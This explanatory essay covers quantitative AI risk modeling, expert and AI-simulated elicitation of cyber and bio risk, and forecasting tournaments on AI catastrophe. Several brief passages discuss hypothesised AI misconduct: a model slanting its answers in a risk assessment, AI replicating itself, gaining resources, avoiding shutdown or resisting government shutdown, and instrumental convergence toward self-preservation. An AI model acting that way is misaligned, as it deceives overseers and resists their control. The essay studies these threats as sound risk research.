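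Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the same trade-off in the design of formal risk models. Splitting a risk into smaller steps makes each step easier to estimate and to match to particular tests, and shows which step a defence should target. But an expert who answers a broad question, such as whether a state's hackers would get into a network, can draw on a general sense of how often they succeed by any means, whereas a list of particular routes will miss some. Experts may also picture different mechanisms for each small step, so that the combined estimate describes no attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues therefore avoid splitting a step when there are good data on how often the whole step succeeds.

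I would put more trust in the steps than in their product.

### From hacking tests to ransomware losses

In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model has the same basic form:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

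The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into the network and running malicious code. If AI raises all four factors by half, damage rises to about five times its original level (1.5⁴), so multiplying modest estimates can produce a large total as easily as a small one.

The team first used incident data and case studies to estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each of these baselines. To see whether such reviews catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning. He objected to all three. The test was tiny, but other teams could easily copy it.

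To estimate what AI adds, the team tied each factor to one of two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag exercises, ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench uses 40 real software vulnerabilities, which the team ranked with the help of an AI model and an expert's check. From each benchmark they picked five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they asked experts to estimate the factor if attackers had full use of an AI and that task was the hardest it could solve reliably, meaning more than nine times in ten.

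The answers form a rough curve from test score to real-world risk. When a new model comes out, anyone can use its score to read a risk estimate off the curve without consulting the experts again. The curve is least reliable where the benchmarks don't test the relevant skill. Neither benchmark measures the ability to deceive people, for example, although phishing depends on it. The risk models also leave out any improvement in defences, and they define "state of the art" as of October 2025, so they don't describe today's AI.

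Human experts worked on only one of the nine models, a ransomware attack on a small company. The team approached 43 people and nine agreed. Following IDEA, the nine experts answered the four-step question, discussed their answers in a workshop run by superforecasters, and answered again. A full set would be 50 estimates per round, one for each of ten factors at five levels of difficulty, but the team skipped steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success. Each estimate included a range and a reason.

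The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't go above 100%. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. A computer program combined the answers by *Monte Carlo simulation*. It repeatedly picked one expert, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values, producing a spread of possible losses.

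Some answers contained visible errors. One expert gave a value a third of the baseline they had been shown, which would mean that AI help made the attackers much worse off. They had probably overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of difficulty. An organiser can automatically flag any estimate that falls below the baseline or fails to rise with difficulty, and ask the expert whether they meant it. Experts also varied in how well their ranges reflected disagreement. The correlation between an estimate's distance from the group and the width of its range ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

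### AI models as stand-in experts

For the other eight attacks, the team used *simulated experts*, five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. To check the method, they also had Claude estimate the small-company ransomware model. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

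Differences of that size compound: three of the four factors are quantities, and if each were 70% lower, the total would be about 1/37 as large. The actual gap in the estimated increase in risk was smaller but could still exceed a factor of ten. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, though this may only be because five characters played by one model are less independent than nine people. The simulated experts' estimates changed little in a second round.

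The simulated experts made errors of their own. They sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task, even though the instructions stated that the AI could do all the easier tasks too. In two models, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the total risk with AI was below the baseline. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. That is possible, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause, which was that the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had.

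A narrower range can lower the average even when the best guess stays the same. For quantities, the models use the formula

mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

With a lowest value of 1, a best guess of 10 and a highest value of 100, the mean is 23.5. If the range narrows to 5–15 and the best guess stays the same, the mean drops to 10. An estimator who is too sure of the best guess can therefore appear to have found that AI makes attacks less harmful.

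Nobody knows whether the human or the simulated experts were closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The comparison is still a reason for caution about the eight models that no human panel estimated, because their totals may be too low in the same way.

### What elicitation still can't do

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues set out the unsolved problems, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. The most basic is that useful estimates require people who understand both AI and a field such as virology or network security, and there are few of them. Superforecasters could fill some of the gap, but it is unclear whether they can judge something as technical as how much a given ability would help with one step of an attack.

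Researchers can produce many simulated experts cheaply, but validating them requires a correct answer to compare them with. Human answers are a poor substitute because groups of people disagree. In an earlier test, the simulated experts closely matched one of two human groups, but that is weak evidence of accuracy unless that group was right. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, since AI models would be estimating the danger of systems much like themselves. A more capable model might recognise that it was taking part in a risk assessment and slant its answers. Ordinary caution and narrow ranges can explain the low estimates in the ransomware comparison, so they are not evidence of slanting, but low estimates would lead a developer to add fewer safeguards.

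Most current models also treat their steps as more independent than they are. An AI that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. Estimating such links quickly becomes impractical, because five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45. Leaving the links out can produce the same kind of error as in the three-step example above, where the answer was a third of the correct value.

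Better tests would reduce the need for expert opinion. Jackson and colleagues see elicitation partly as a way to make up for evaluations that don't measure what a risk model needs, such as how an attack fares against defenders who respond. In the meantime, they suggest building several models on different assumptions and comparing them. Two models may give very different estimates of the total damage but both imply that one defence would prevent more of it than another. A company deciding where to spend its security budget can use that ranking. A regulator who wants to cap the total risk needs more than a ranking, because a model that covers only selected attacks gives only a lower bound on the total.

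## Checking experts' forecasts against what happened

Nobody can yet score a panel's forecasts of catastrophe against the outcome. A partial substitute is to ask the same people about both the near and the far future, score the near-term answers, and see whether the most accurate forecasters agree about the far future. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. A few months later, FRI began a tournament that tried to work around both problems.

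### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons. Its 172 questions had deadlines from 2024 to 2100. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only specialists or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts throughout.

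FRI paid participants for accuracy on questions with deadlines up to 2030. For questions with later deadlines, it rewarded them for predicting what other participants would say. It also gave prizes for well-argued explanations, so participants had a financial reason to try to change one another's minds.

Hadshar, in a summary written with FRI, gives these median forecasts for AI:

| Event | Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
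|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Same event | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Same event | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median forecast for the probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the gap between the two groups, in percentage points, was largest for AI risk and smallest for nuclear war.

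Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AI able to substitute fully and cheaply for human labour had arrived by 2070. Among those who responded, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high. For extinction by 2200, on the same assumption, the medians were 3% and 7%, so some of the remaining disagreement was about how soon such AI would become deadly after it arrived.

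The gap mattered less for some decisions than you might expect from its size. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Why four months of debate changed so little

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they don't risk being embarrassed by the outcome soon. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

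Extreme long-range forecasts are weak evidence of bias, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it surpasses people would make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100 even without bias. The overestimates are stronger evidence, because the participants had spent months reading one another's arguments.

The debate also went poorly. In comments on FRI's announcement, participants described slow written exchanges in teams of about a dozen people, most with anonymous usernames. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and having forgotten the details by the time it came. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Perhaps more participants would have changed their minds if they had talked instead of writing.

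The experts were also not a representative sample of their fields. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long treated AI as a major danger. The experts' 3% forecast may therefore reflect how they were recruited as much as their expertise.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had expected much less progress than occurred on four measures of AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to each result.

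| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Treated as a yes-or-no question, the olympiad forecast gives Brier scores of

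superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

The worst possible score is 1, and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. Both groups did badly, and their scores look similar even though the experts gave the event almost four times the probability that the other group did.

One such miss proves little, since events given a 2.3% probability should happen about once in 43 times. The four misses in the table, all in the same direction, are good evidence that forecasters misjudged the pace of AI. They are closer to one large error than to four separate ones, because a single mistaken belief about that pace would produce all four. Multiplying the probabilities as if the results were independent gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts, which makes the results look less likely than they were.

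Forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups were also too optimistic about the cost of green hydrogen, and the experts were again further off. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so their better AI scores may partly reflect a general expectation of rapid change.

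Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and these experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the third percentile of the tournament.

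The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend, and even the median did not beat the second. FRI explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. Still, near-term forecasts about AI should start from the current trend and depart from it only for a reason.

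The tournament's organisers had hoped to use accuracy on near-term questions to judge whose long-run forecasts to believe, but the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. More questions will resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability of this at 1%, and experts put it at 9%.

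### Forecasts of AI progress since the tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel has had similar surprises. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked how long the best time horizon at an 80% success rate would be by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for members of the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

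The panel seems to have expected time horizons to follow an older, slower trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written earlier in the year, estimated that they were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Starting from 1.5 hours in late April, threefold growth would give about 3.2 hours by the end of December, and tenfold growth about 7.5. The panel's medians were all close to 3.2 hours. This was reasonable, because the post itself predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic had also announced Mythos in April, so some of the error may have come from misjudging a measurement METR had yet to publish rather than future progress.

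Other LEAP forecasts were further off. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own answers as a panel member alongside other people's. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd attributes his early errors partly to assuming that progress would slow halfway back to its pre-2024 rate.

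AI's progress in mathematical research surprised experts even more. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem of that kind in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that LEAP's median expert later gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. That summer, top human and AI forecasters had given only a 5% chance of this happening in 2026, Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. If AI did solve one, the 60% forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but the score doesn't reflect how wrong the experts were about the date, because the forecast covered only whether it would happen by 2040.

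Forecasters have not always underestimated progress. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts about 2025 by 421 people who had answered an AI Digest survey. Most of them expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 or soon after. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated the score on one coding benchmark, predicting 88% when the result was 80.9%, and underestimated the score on a hacking benchmark, predicting 62% when it was 82%. They predicted that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion, almost double. As in the XPT, accuracy did little to settle the larger dispute, because people who expected human-level machines before 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later.

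One survey question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high". The median forecaster gave this a 30% chance, and it happened. But OpenAI first applied the "high" rating, to ChatGPT agent, as a precaution without definitive evidence. The question tested whether people could predict a company's decision, which is easier to score than the danger itself but may not closely reflect it.

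Events may have narrowed a disagreement between AI experts and superforecasters of the kind that debate had not resolved. LEAP twice asked both groups how important AI would be by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-level scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 between mid-2025 and spring 2026, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, cutting the gap by about half. However, this was a different question from the one about extinction, and 74% of participants moved by no more than one level.

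### A virology test that AI had already passed

Errors in forecasting AI capabilities matter more when estimates of harm depend on those forecasts. In the FRI study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed more than 100,000 people. Participants then estimated this probability again for thirteen scenarios, each of which assumed that AI had reached a particular ability by early 2026, and for several combinations of safeguards.

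The median expert put the risk at 0.3% for the year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top-performing team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of a group of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

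Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. When the researchers checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. This mistake could have made the participants' risk estimates too low. An expert who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if AI passes the test can give AI at most a 20% chance of passing in time, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once this expert learns that AI has passed, consistency seems to require raising the estimate to 1.5%, five times the original.

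There are two good reasons not to make that jump automatically. An early pass would suggest faster AI progress in general, so the 1.5% doesn't isolate the effect of virology skill. Alexander describes this known flaw of conditional forecasts. Experts who see a model pass may also decide that the test was a less reliable sign of danger than they had thought.

The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the results with predictions that 77 forecasters had made beforehand. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with AI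 as well. The actual figures were 6.6% (about five people) and 5.2% (about four).

These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI, but they are far below the roughly 21 successes the median forecaster expected in the AI group. Virologists did worst, predicting a 40% success rate with AI, while superforecasters predicted 16%. Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of estimates narrowed.

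Forecasters had therefore underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the lab. A catastrophe depends much more directly on help in the lab than on test performance, so evidence that experts underestimate benchmark scores is not, on its own, evidence that they underestimate the risk of catastrophe. Results from the 2022 tournament also support this. When superforecasters assumed that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, their estimate of extinction risk rose more than fourfold, but it was still half what the experts had estimated without that assumption.

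This offers little reassurance because the trial tested mid-2025 models, and forecasters said that a fivefold benefit in a later trial would raise their estimate of the outbreak risk to 0.7%.

### How little a short record can reveal

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 independent dangers a 1% chance, and the true chance is 5%. The probability that none of them happens is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Someone who understates the risk fivefold will therefore see nothing go wrong more than a third of the time, and in those cases will get a better Brier score than a colleague who correctly says 5%. It would take 59 such questions to bring the chance that nothing goes wrong below 5%, and more if the dangers tend to occur together. No forecaster has a record that long on AI disasters.

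Larger records exist of forecasts about benchmarks, revenue and elections, but skill in those subjects may not carry over to catastrophic risk. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. The scenario's technical forecasts, such as chatbots developing into agents, mostly held up, but its forecasts about politics and culture mostly did not. Nardo expects politics and the economy to matter more from now on, which would make past success in predicting capability trends a weaker reason to trust a forecaster.

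The published record supports suspicion of any forecast that puts a benchmark score well below the current trend, whoever made it. A group's median forecast is usually a better guide than any one member's. But the record gives little reason to prefer the experts' 3% estimate of extinction risk to the superforecasters' 0.38%, or the reverse.

### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

Organisers can still try to find out who is reliable before the important questions resolve. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that adds *seed questions*, often about ten, from the experts' own field. The organiser knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, experts give a low, a middle and a high value, and they think the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below the first, 50% below the second and 95% below the third. If they are well calibrated, about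 5% of the true answers will fall below their low value, 45% in each of the two middle intervals and 5% above their high value.

The organiser then gives each expert a weight:

weight = calibration score × information score

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance as the expert being scored. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, so experts can't earn much weight by giving extremely wide ones. Experts whose calibration score falls below a chosen cut-off get no weight.

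Two hypothetical experts each answer ten seed questions. For the first, one true answer falls below the range, four fall in each of the two middle intervals and one falls above, which gives a calibration score of about 0.83. The second is overconfident, with three true answers below the range, two in each middle interval and three above, and scores about 0.002. Even if the second expert's narrower ranges give an information score three times as high, the first expert gets more than 100 times the weight.

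Weighting experts by their accuracy on seed questions requires seed questions that draw on the same skill as the question of interest. Finding them is realistic for parts of a risk model, such as how many ransomware attacks small companies report in a year, but much harder for extinction. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), short-run accuracy was unrelated to long-run views, so giving more weight to people with good near-term scores would probably have changed the group's estimate of extinction risk very little.

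### Rewarding predictions of what others will say

*Reciprocal scoring*, which FRI used for the XPT's distant deadlines, doesn't require knowing the outcome. Forecasters predict another capable group's answer to the same question, and whoever comes closest earns the most. If the other group is trying hard to reach the truth and can't coordinate with the forecasters, the best way to predict its answer is usually to work out the truth. The organiser can pay everyone within weeks, even for a question about 2100.

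The method has done well in one experiment on questions that could be checked. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes how researchers randomly assigned people to forecast with no accuracy incentive, with pay for matching the outcome, or with pay for predicting superforecasters' answers. Those paid to predict superforecasters were significantly more accurate than those with no incentive, and slightly but not significantly less accurate than those paid on outcomes. They also spent as much time and consulted as many sources. But the superforecasters were a separate group with a known record, and the method is less secure when two groups of unproven forecasters predict each other.

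Reciprocal scoring also rewards shared mistakes. In 2022, someone who knew that AI would reach olympiad gold by 2025 would have had to predict that superforecasters would say about 2% to get a good reciprocal score. The XPT let participants give their own forecasts separately, so dissenters could record what they believed, but the reward for long-range questions still went to people who accurately predicted others' forecasts.

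This makes one of the tournament's results hard to interpret. The top fifth of participants by reciprocal score gave lower estimates of human extinction from AI by 2100, with medians of 0.088% among 16 superforecasters and 0.24% among five experts. These low estimates deserve more weight if predicting others well is a sign of accuracy. But superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and both groups predicted experts equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts, so they may already know one another's opinions.

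AI models may offer another way around slow feedback, because they can quickly build a long record by answering thousands of questions that do resolve. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reports that a model matched superforecasters on FRI's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. FRI now publishes the median forecast of four leading models. In September, the median was 6% for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, compared with 2% from LEAP's experts on a similar question. However, AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, as human forecasters have, and the models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

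## Finding out why researchers disagree

Two researchers who give very different probabilities of catastrophe may know different facts, expect different things to happen in the next few years, or weigh the same argument differently. An *adversarial collaboration* is a way to find out which. People who disagree work together, usually with a neutral moderator. Each has to state the other side's view fairly, and both sides try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

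The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) organised an adversarial collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023, after its 2022 tournament had failed to bring the views of experts and superforecasters closer together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

### Eight weeks, 22 people and 250 ideas

FRI recruited eleven "sceptics" and eleven "concerned" participants. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and FRI expected each to put the risk above 10%. It found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

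They disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million.

The sceptics began by reading the case for concern. Both groups then argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The callers summarised each other's views and tried to think of *cruxes*, here meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change somebody's estimate for 2100. Participants and staff came up with about 250. The staff turned the most promising into 33 precise questions. Participants spent up to ten minutes on each of these, and about an hour on each of four questions.

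For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The staff worked out the probability of catastrophe if it didn't. Suppose Alice puts catastrophe at 20%. She gives some dangerous ability a 35% chance of appearing by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 28% if it did. To be consistent, she must lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't:

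(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 ≈ 0.157

The *value of information* of a question is the amount of uncertainty that someone expects its answer to remove. A standard measure of the uncertainty in a probability p is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy (H), the measure of uncertainty used here, is zero at 0% and 100% and highest at 50%. With base-10 logarithms, Alice starts at H(0.20) = 0.217. She expects to end at 0.35 × H(0.28) + 0.65 × H(0.157) = 0.213, so the question removes about 2% of her uncertainty. The concerned group's best questions removed about the same share. When each participant's own best question was used instead, the median share removed was 5.3% for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics.

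Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate contributed little to even this small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention AI had begun to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

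FRI also scored how far each answer would bring a sceptic and a concerned participant together. The best question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a test environment. It was the strongest crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs. The pair with the median score, under the aliases Blake and Yael, gave these answers:

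| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Catastrophe by 2100, before knowing | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

FRI combined the probabilities in the first row using the geometric mean of odds, which gives 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that figure gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. FRI scored disagreement on a logarithmic scale and reported 21.48, which is 1.22 points (about 5%) less than the original gap.

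The improvement is small partly because people can't expect their own estimates to move in a particular direction. Yael's two possible estimates average 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%, which is Yael's starting estimate. If Blake had also given the abilities a 31.5% chance, the expected gap would have stayed at 22.7 points. It shrinks only because Blake thinks the abilities are less likely, so the combined forecast gives the reassuring result more weight than Yael does.

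If evaluators found nothing, Yael would therefore become somewhat less worried and Blake's estimate would barely change. If they found the abilities, the gap between Yael and Blake would widen. Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake, raising the group's median from 0.1% to 1%. But a low estimate limits how much anyone can expect to change their mind. Someone whose estimate is 0.12% can give at most a 1.2% chance to any discovery that would raise it to 10%.

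Some questions would widen the gap between the groups. If, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers had halved their own estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. The 22 participants also disagreed about whether a year of more than 15% global economic growth by 2070 would make catastrophe more likely. Ten thought it would, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

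### Waiting until 2100 would settle little

Suppose an outsider thinks the 20% view and the 0.12% view are equally likely to be right, and 2100 arrives without a catastrophe. The first view gave that outcome a probability of 0.80 and the second gave it 0.9988. The odds move towards the second view by a factor of

0.9988 / 0.80 ≈ 1.25

If no catastrophe happens, the outsider's confidence in the 20% view falls from 50% to about 44%. A catastrophe would multiply the odds in favor of that view by about 167, but it would then be too late to use the information.

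Earlier events can be more informative if the two groups give them very different probabilities. The table shows the same calculation applied to the groups' median forecasts for four events by 2030.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | Shift if it happens | Shift if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25 towards concerned | 1.3 towards sceptics |
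| A developer tries to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 6 towards concerned | 1.4 towards sceptics |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% | 3% | 5.7 towards concerned | 1.2 towards sceptics |
| AI solves the Collatz conjecture or an open Hilbert or Millennium Prize problem | 10% | 20% | 2 towards sceptics | 1.1 towards concerned |

If evaluators have found nothing by the end of 2030, that will be slightly stronger evidence for the sceptics than humanity's survival to 2100 would be, and it will be available 70 years sooner.

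On the mathematics question, by contrast, the sceptics' probability that AI would find a solution by 2030 was twice the concerned group's, so a solution by then would count in the sceptics' favour.

Good forecasts for 2030 would not settle who is right about 2100. A shift in the table supports a group's beliefs as a whole, but a group that is right about mathematics can still be wrong about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions had almost no relation to their long-run estimates. The four events are also related, so multiplying the factors together would overstate the evidence.

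People may not react to an event as they said they would. The concerned group expected to be slightly less worried after an AI breakthrough in mathematics (20%) than without one (23.75%). Participants had ten minutes for that question, and their quick answers could be unstable. The concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe after a pair of escalating disasters caused by AI was 37% when they first considered it and 17% when they had an hour. Participants may also have pictured different events. Someone who fears AI might imagine a model that resists a government's attempts to shut it down, while a sceptic might imagine a harmless demonstration that technically meets the same definition.

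### What the two groups disagreed about

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against the first, which was that the groups had not engaged with each other or had misunderstood each other's arguments. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. In a final survey, each side summarised most of the other's case well.

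A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics' account left out one of the concerned group's main arguments, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Being able to repeat an argument is also a fairly low standard of understanding. Still, it is hard to argue that the sceptics simply hadn't heard the case.

The second explanation, different expectations about the years to 2030, accounted for only a small part of the gap, at least on the questions the participants thought of. The third, different expectations about the longer term, accounted for much more. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics. But the median date by which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force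 shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

The sceptics expected a long delay between capable AI and dominant AI. They thought a "long tail" of important tasks would still need people, robotics would lag, and companies and governments would be slow to adopt AI or would choose not to use it. Many in the concerned group thought AI would speed up its own development and could act in the physical world through computers and the people it persuaded or paid.

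The groups were much closer when the question covered a thousand years and included lesser disasters, such as the loss of half the population or a collapse in human well-being. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance of at least one disaster, and the median sceptic 30%. The figures were 35% and 7.6% for the period before 2100, and 1% and 20% for 2200 to 3023. Much of the disagreement was therefore about when AI would be dangerous rather than whether it would be. Forecasts for the year 3000 deserve very little trust, but they show that the sceptics didn't consider AI harmless.

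The groups also disagreed about what goals an advanced AI would have. The sceptics argued that only a small share of possible goals would lead an AI to kill everyone, and that nobody had shown such goals to be likely. The concerned group replied that an AI with almost any ambitious goal might remove people because they were in the way or might interfere. This argument applies *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation.

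The demanding definition of catastrophe explains only part of the gap. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 32% and 1%. Even that question excludes some outcomes people fear. Another commenter expected most AI takeovers to leave the economy growing and many people alive, and thought FRI's definition covered only about a quarter of the catastrophic takeovers they had in mind.

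The fourth explanation was that the groups reason differently about the world in general. The sceptics asked how many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group asked how many would have to go right for it to survive. This repeats the problem of splitting an event into steps, because each group multiplied probabilities in the direction that favoured its conclusion. The sceptics also started from how slowly the world usually changes, and the concerned group from how many large mammals died out after humans arrived.

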